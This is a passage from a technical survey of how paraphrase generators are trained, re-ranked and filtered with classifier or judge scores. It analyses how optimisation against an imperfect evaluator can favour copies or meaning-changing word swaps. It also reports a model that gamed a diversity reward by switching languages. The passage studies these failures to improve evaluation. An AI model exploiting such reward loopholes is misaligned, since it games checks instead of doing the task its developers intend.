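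Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, come closer to using a paraphrase classifier. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reword factual questions and had a much larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge whether each rewording kept the meaning. Rewordings that fail get a reward of 0, whatever their other scores. Among those that pass, the reward is highest for the ones that differ most from the other rewordings of the same question. This discourages the model from copying the question every time, but a single copy among several free rewordings could still differ enough from them to score well.

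Results from models without such training suggest that a judge of meaning, used alone, would favour rewordings that stay close to the original. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge accepted 98.7% of the rewordings by Qwen3-8B, more than for any other model. Yu and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' rewordings as conservative or near-copies, and their diversity score was only 0.48. The untrained version of their own generator scored 0.90 for diversity, but the judge accepted only 64.7% of its rewordings. Training raised these figures to 0.93 and 87.5%.

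The second stage of training creates an unusually strong incentive to change the meaning, because the generator gets a reward only if a question-answering model that answered the original question correctly gets the rewording wrong. The easiest way to achieve this is to ask a different question. If "Which team beat Brazil?" becomes "Which team did Brazil beat?", a correct answer to the new question will count as wrong. Only the judge is there to catch such changes, and the 87.5% comes from the same judge, so that figure can't be used to detect the changes it missed.

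GPT-5's answers provide an independent but indirect check on the judge. GPT-5 should usually answer a changed question differently, so rewordings that passed the judge but altered the question should mostly produce wrong answers. Among questions GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, a single rewording passed the judge and produced a wrong answer in 9.9% of cases on one dataset, 8.3% on another and 6.2% on TruthfulQA. Unless many of the altered questions happened to have the same answer, no more than about a tenth of these rewordings can have changed the meaning and still passed the judge. This figure isn't comparable with BERT's 90% acceptance rate for PAWS swaps, because nobody knows how many of this generator's attempts were swaps.

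Rewards for new wording have also caused problems. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model trained on mathematics questions was rewarded for using many different four-word sequences. It often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), like *Hallucination-R1*, guards against such behaviour by rewarding diversity only among rewrites that pass a separate check. This design depends heavily on the check, because the diversity reward favours any unusual outputs that get past it.

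Training directly on human preferences removes the need for a learned scorer. *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) trained a generator on paraphrases that people had ranked, using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely. Annotators then ranked 260 sets of outputs from four models. This model came first in 49% of them according to a figure caption and 40% according to the text, against 33% for a model trained only by imitation. Annotators gave the lowest rank to outputs that were invalid or made the wrong kind of change, so a swap that altered the meaning should have done badly, but the result doesn't show how often that happened.

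A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct report of a generator learning to swap words in ways that change the meaning. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of the studies above reports how many outputs reordered the input's words and changed its meaning. Copying is easier to notice, since researchers routinely measure overlap with the input.

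## Selection evidence: filtering and re-ranking generated paraphrases

A paraphrase classifier can also affect a generator's output without reinforcement learning. The generator produces several candidates, the classifier scores them, and a simple rule selects which ones to use. Best-of-n selection, also called re-ranking, keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. Filtering keeps every pair of source sentence and paraphrase whose score passes a threshold, and developers often train another generator on those pairs.

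Roy and Grangier (2019), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing without Translation*, point out that a program with a reliable metric for similarity and fluency could generate paraphrases by searching for the highest-scoring sentence. The same search finds sentences that the metric scores too highly if the metric is unreliable and the candidates include any.

### Five candidates and two rules

Suppose a generator writes five candidate paraphrases of "Flights from New York to Florida". The similarity scores below are invented to illustrate an evaluator that recognises synonyms but mostly ignores word order. The last column shows the actual share of each candidate's words that also appear in the input.

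| Candidate | Keeps the meaning? | Similarity | Words found in the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights from New York to Florida | yes | 1.00 | 100% |
| Flights from Florida to New York | no | 0.98 | 100% |
| Flights to Florida from NYC | yes | 0.93 | 80% |
| Florida to NYC plane tickets | no | 0.88 | 40% |
| Please find me a plane to Florida, leaving from New York | yes | 0.78 | 45% |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.85 keeps the copy and both sentences that reverse the route, but discards the correct paraphrase with the freest wording. Best-of-five selection returns the copy.

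An upper limit on word overlap can exclude correct paraphrases and keep wrong ones. If at most half of a candidate's words may come from the input, the limit excludes the copy and the plain swap, but also the correct paraphrase "Flights to Florida from NYC". The only candidate that passes both the overlap limit and the similarity rule is "Florida to NYC plane tickets", which wrongly reverses the route. Its synonyms keep the overlap low, and its similarity score stays high because the evaluator scores synonyms as matches and is barely sensitive to word order.

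### How much selection can amplify an error

Best-of-n selection can return an output only if the generator produces it at least once in n samples. Selection can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

The invented generator from the theoretical argument copies its input 5% of the time and writes a swap 0.1% of the time. If the evaluator always scores copies highest and swaps second, choosing the best of 20 candidates produces a copy for 64% of inputs (1 − 0.95²⁰). With copies banned, it produces a swap for 2%. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty could in theory bring the same generator to 94% swaps. Selection is thus much safer than reinforcement learning when an error is rare, but it offers little protection against an error the generator makes often.

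This bound covers a single round. Suppose a second generator is trained on the selected outputs, reproduces their 2% swap rate, and then goes through best-of-20 selection itself. 33% of its selected outputs would then be swaps. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the second generator reproduces the error rate exactly and can write a swap for any input.

A threshold filter has a similar bound. If it keeps one pair in ten, an error can be at most ten times as common among the pairs it keeps as it was before filtering.

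### Re-ranking with ERAP's reward

Sancheti and colleagues tested re-ranking as an alternative to training ERAP with reinforcement learning. They used a generator that was fine-tuned on caption pairs and had no information about the relation the user wanted. They generated up to 20 outputs by nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most probable ones, and kept the output with the highest ERAP reward for that relation.

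The oracle, the entailment classifier inside that reward, labeled 40.15% of single samples as having the requested relation. This rose to 56.67% for the best of 5, 62.67% for the best of 10 and 66.85% for the best of 20, which was nearly as high as ERAP's score. Human judges rated the best-of-20 outputs much lower.

| System | Requested relation, oracle | Requested relation, people | Similarity, people | Grammar, people |
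| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned generator | – | – | 3.87 | 4.83 |
| The same, best of 20 | 66.85% | 28% | 3.05 | 4.27 |
| Generator fine-tuned with the relation as input | 70.24% | 48% | 3.80 | 4.68 |
| ERAP | 68.61% | 64% | 3.95 | 4.42 |

The oracle's percentages cover the whole test set, while people judged only 25 outputs per system. For re-ranking, 28% means 7 of 25 outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 48%. The top of that range is well below 66.85%, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the gap. The oracle's ordinary error rate doesn't either, since it classified 81.55% of the human-written pairs correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 candidates can be expected to select sentences that the oracle gets wrong, and that seems to have happened here.

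But nobody rated the single samples, so we can't tell whether the gap grew with the number of candidates or was large from the start.

The fall in similarity from 3.87 to 3.05 is harder to interpret. Requests for a more general or more specific sentence lower similarity by design, but ERAP handled the same mix of requests and still scored 3.95, so they probably account for only part of the fall. Sancheti and colleagues' default also generates candidates differently, using beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence, while the re-ranked outputs came from random sampling. Some of the fall may come from sampling, which selection failed to correct for. Raters didn't see more new wording either, as diversity fell from 3.10 to 2.89.

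Re-ranking also can't help if all the candidates are bad. For "a ribbon is being twirled by a girl in pink", one re-ranked output was "a girl is talking to a girl in a pink built". That output apparently came from a weaker generator, trained only on the small caption dataset.

### What a similarity threshold throws away

Filtered corpora provide evidence on a much larger scale. *ParaNMT-50M* (Wieting and Gimpel, 2017) machine-translated the Czech half of a Czech–English corpus into English and paired each translation with the existing English sentence, producing more than 50 million pairs. Its paraphrase score averages the word vectors in each sentence and takes the cosine between the two averages, so two sentences with the same words in a different order score 1.

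Two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. A strong paraphrase has the same meaning apart from unimportant details. Trigram overlap measures how many three-word sequences the two sentences in a pair share.

| Paraphrase score | Pairs (millions) | Mean trigram overlap | Strong paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.02 | 15% |
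| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 0.35 | 86% |

A threshold of 0.8 would discard 62% of these pairs and raise the share of strong paraphrases from about 56% to 86%. It would also discard roughly 11 million of the 26 million strong paraphrases estimated from these percentages. The threshold improves quality, but it also favours pairs with similar wording, because pairs in the lower ranges share far fewer word sequences.

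The table doesn't show how many high-scoring pairs were swaps. There were probably few, because both English sentences correspond to the same Czech one and a translation system is unlikely to exchange two names. Filtering by score would not remove these swaps, but it cannot add errors that aren't already in the data.

Wieting and Gimpel used the score to choose 5 million pairs for training sentence embeddings, limiting each sentence to 30 tokens. They also tried filtering by trigram overlap and by the translation system's own score. The best results of the three methods differed by only 0.2 points on a similarity benchmark, so the choice of filter hardly mattered for training embeddings.

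### Adding an upper limit on overlap

A generator needs training pairs that differ in wording. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, therefore filtered ParaNMT-50M much more severely:

- they removed pairs with more than 50% overlap in single words or three-word sequences;
- they removed pairs in which the shared words had less than 50% reordering;
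- they removed pairs that scored below 0.7 on an embedding model for similarity.

Only 75,000 of the 50 million pairs were left, or about 1 in 670. The first rule removes all copies and all swaps that keep the same words. The second can remove correct paraphrases and let wrong ones pass. It removes "NYC to Florida plane tickets" as a paraphrase of "Flights from New York to Florida" because the shared words, "to" and "Florida", are in the same order. The incorrect "Florida to NYC plane tickets" passes because it reverses them.

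Most reordering in back-translated text presumably preserves the meaning. But the filter is so strict that an error occurring once in 100,000 unfiltered pairs could make up as much as 0.7% of the final data if every such pair passed. Krishna and colleagues had people rate 150 outputs from each style-transfer system, but those ratings don't directly measure how many of the 75,000 training pairs were wrong.

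*Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization* (Jung, West and colleagues, 2023) uses an entailment classifier to filter paraphrases generated by GPT-2. GPT-2 writes 100 possible next sentences for the same passage, and every pair of them is a candidate. To pass the filter, a pair needs an entailment probability of at least 0.75 in both directions. The two sentences must also have a ROUGE-L of at most 0.75, and their grammatical trees must differ by at least 12 edits. A final step removes near-duplicate pairs.

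Jung and colleagues added the tree rule because a few synonyms are enough to get around a limit on word overlap. The tree rule would catch a long sentence in which only two cities were swapped, since the grammatical structure stays nearly the same. ROUGE-L might miss the swap because it depends on word order. "Flights from Florida to New York" has a ROUGE-L of only 0.67 with "Flights from New York to Florida", although all the words are the same.

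Neither rule helps if a paraphrase changes the sentence's structure as well as its meaning, which leaves the entailment classifier as the only protection. For example, "The snake is bitten by the tiger" has a different structure from "The snake bites the tiger", and a longer paraphrase of this kind could easily satisfy both rules.

Roy and Grangier give a real example of this kind of error, from a generator trained on ordinary text without any classifier reward. The input describes leaders who criticize "aiding countries not fulfilling their promise to provide funds" on time. In the output, they criticize "helping countries meet their pledge not to provide funds" on time. The three synonyms are correct, but "not" has moved, so in the output the countries have promised to withhold the money.

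The full sentences have a ROUGE-L of about 0.77, so the 0.75 limit would narrowly exclude the pair, mostly because the rest of the sentence hardly changed. The two quoted phrases alone score 0.56, so the same error would pass if the rest were reworded more. This is one of only four printed examples, too few to judge how common such errors are, but it shows that a generator can make them without being rewarded for them.

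Roy and Grangier controlled overlap differently. They adjusted how randomly their generators chose words until the average overlap with the input matched the overlap between human translations (20.9 BLEU). They found that more random outputs overlapped less but were also less fluent and less accurate. Reducing overlap can therefore leave more errors for a filter to catch.

### Training on the selected pairs

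Jung and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on 400,000 filtered pairs, had it paraphrase new sentences, applied the same filters to its outputs and trained it again on those that passed. On MRPC, this second round of selection raised the model's score on BERT-iBLEU, a metric that rewards similarity and penalises copying, from 64.0 to 67.1.

Six people then rated each of 200 paraphrases per model on a scale from 1 to 3. The final model averaged 2.55 for faithfulness to the input and 2.40 for dissimilarity, while ChatGPT averaged 2.37 and 2.38. This is good evidence that two rounds of selection need not damage the meaning or lead to copying. As with RbM, though, average ratings can't rule out a few swaps.

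The filters let some changes of meaning through, if the printed examples are typical. One pair matches a sentence about third-party apps using an Android camera with another about developers using camera features "to create custom apps", a purpose the first sentence doesn't mention. Jung and colleagues note that their filters stay fixed throughout, and they suggest training the filter together with the generator in future work. With fixed filters, an error that passes in the first round can pass again in the second.

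They also applied the filters to 2.1 million paraphrases by ChatGPT. This removed 84% of the pairs, mostly because the two sentences were too similar in wording or the pair duplicated another, and left about 340,000. A model trained on the smaller set scored slightly higher on BERT-iBLEU than one trained on all the pairs (64.1 compared with 62.9), but the metric gives higher scores to new wording, which the filters also select for.

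### Paraphrases from large language models

With stronger generators, some developers rely less on filtering. Jayawardena and Yapa collected about 750,000 source sentences for ParaFusion, removed around 50,000 offensive ones, and asked ChatGPT for five paraphrases of each remaining sentence. They also removed about 10,000 sentences that weren't in English. They set no minimum similarity or maximum overlap. They combined the sources and paraphrases into about 2 million unique pairs.

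Four annotators rated about 7,000 pairs from ParaFusion and the older corpora it drew on. ParaFusion scored slightly higher for similarity (4.46 against 4.36 out of 5) and much higher for new vocabulary (3.09 against 2.29). GPT-4, given the same instructions, rated ParaFusion's similarity at 4.94, so a filter based on its ratings might miss differences in meaning that people notice. Jayawardena and Yapa also warn that the many pairs of identical sentences in the older corpora could teach a generator to copy.

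Averaging similarity and new wording separately can hide bad pairs. Krishna and colleagues showed this with a system that either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. When they averaged each score over the test set before combining them, the system got 58.9 on a formality task, just above two trained systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When they combined the scores for each sentence first, it got 7.3, while the trained systems got 20.0 and 18.6. A mixture of copies and unrelated sentences could also look acceptable on average, although ParaFusion's high human similarity ratings suggest that very few of its pairs are unrelated.

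Recent pipelines still use simple thresholds. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests image-segmentation models with reworded instructions, filters paraphrases by cosine similarity using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It compares thresholds on annotated examples and uses 0.825, at which precision was 0.671, so about a third of the accepted sentences were not paraphrases according to the annotations. It combines this filter with a language-model check, which had low precision on its own.

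*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) instead asked ChatGPT for loose paraphrases with a different sentence structure and kept those with a word overlap below 0.65, about 2,000 in all. This limit excludes copies and simple word swaps, but it can't detect a sentence that reverses the meaning in new words.

*FlexiDataGen* (2025), a system for generating training data, accepts paraphrases above a similarity threshold and tries again if none passes. After a set number of failed attempts, it keeps the original prompt. This preserves meaning, but it puts copies into the data for the inputs that are hardest to paraphrase under that threshold.
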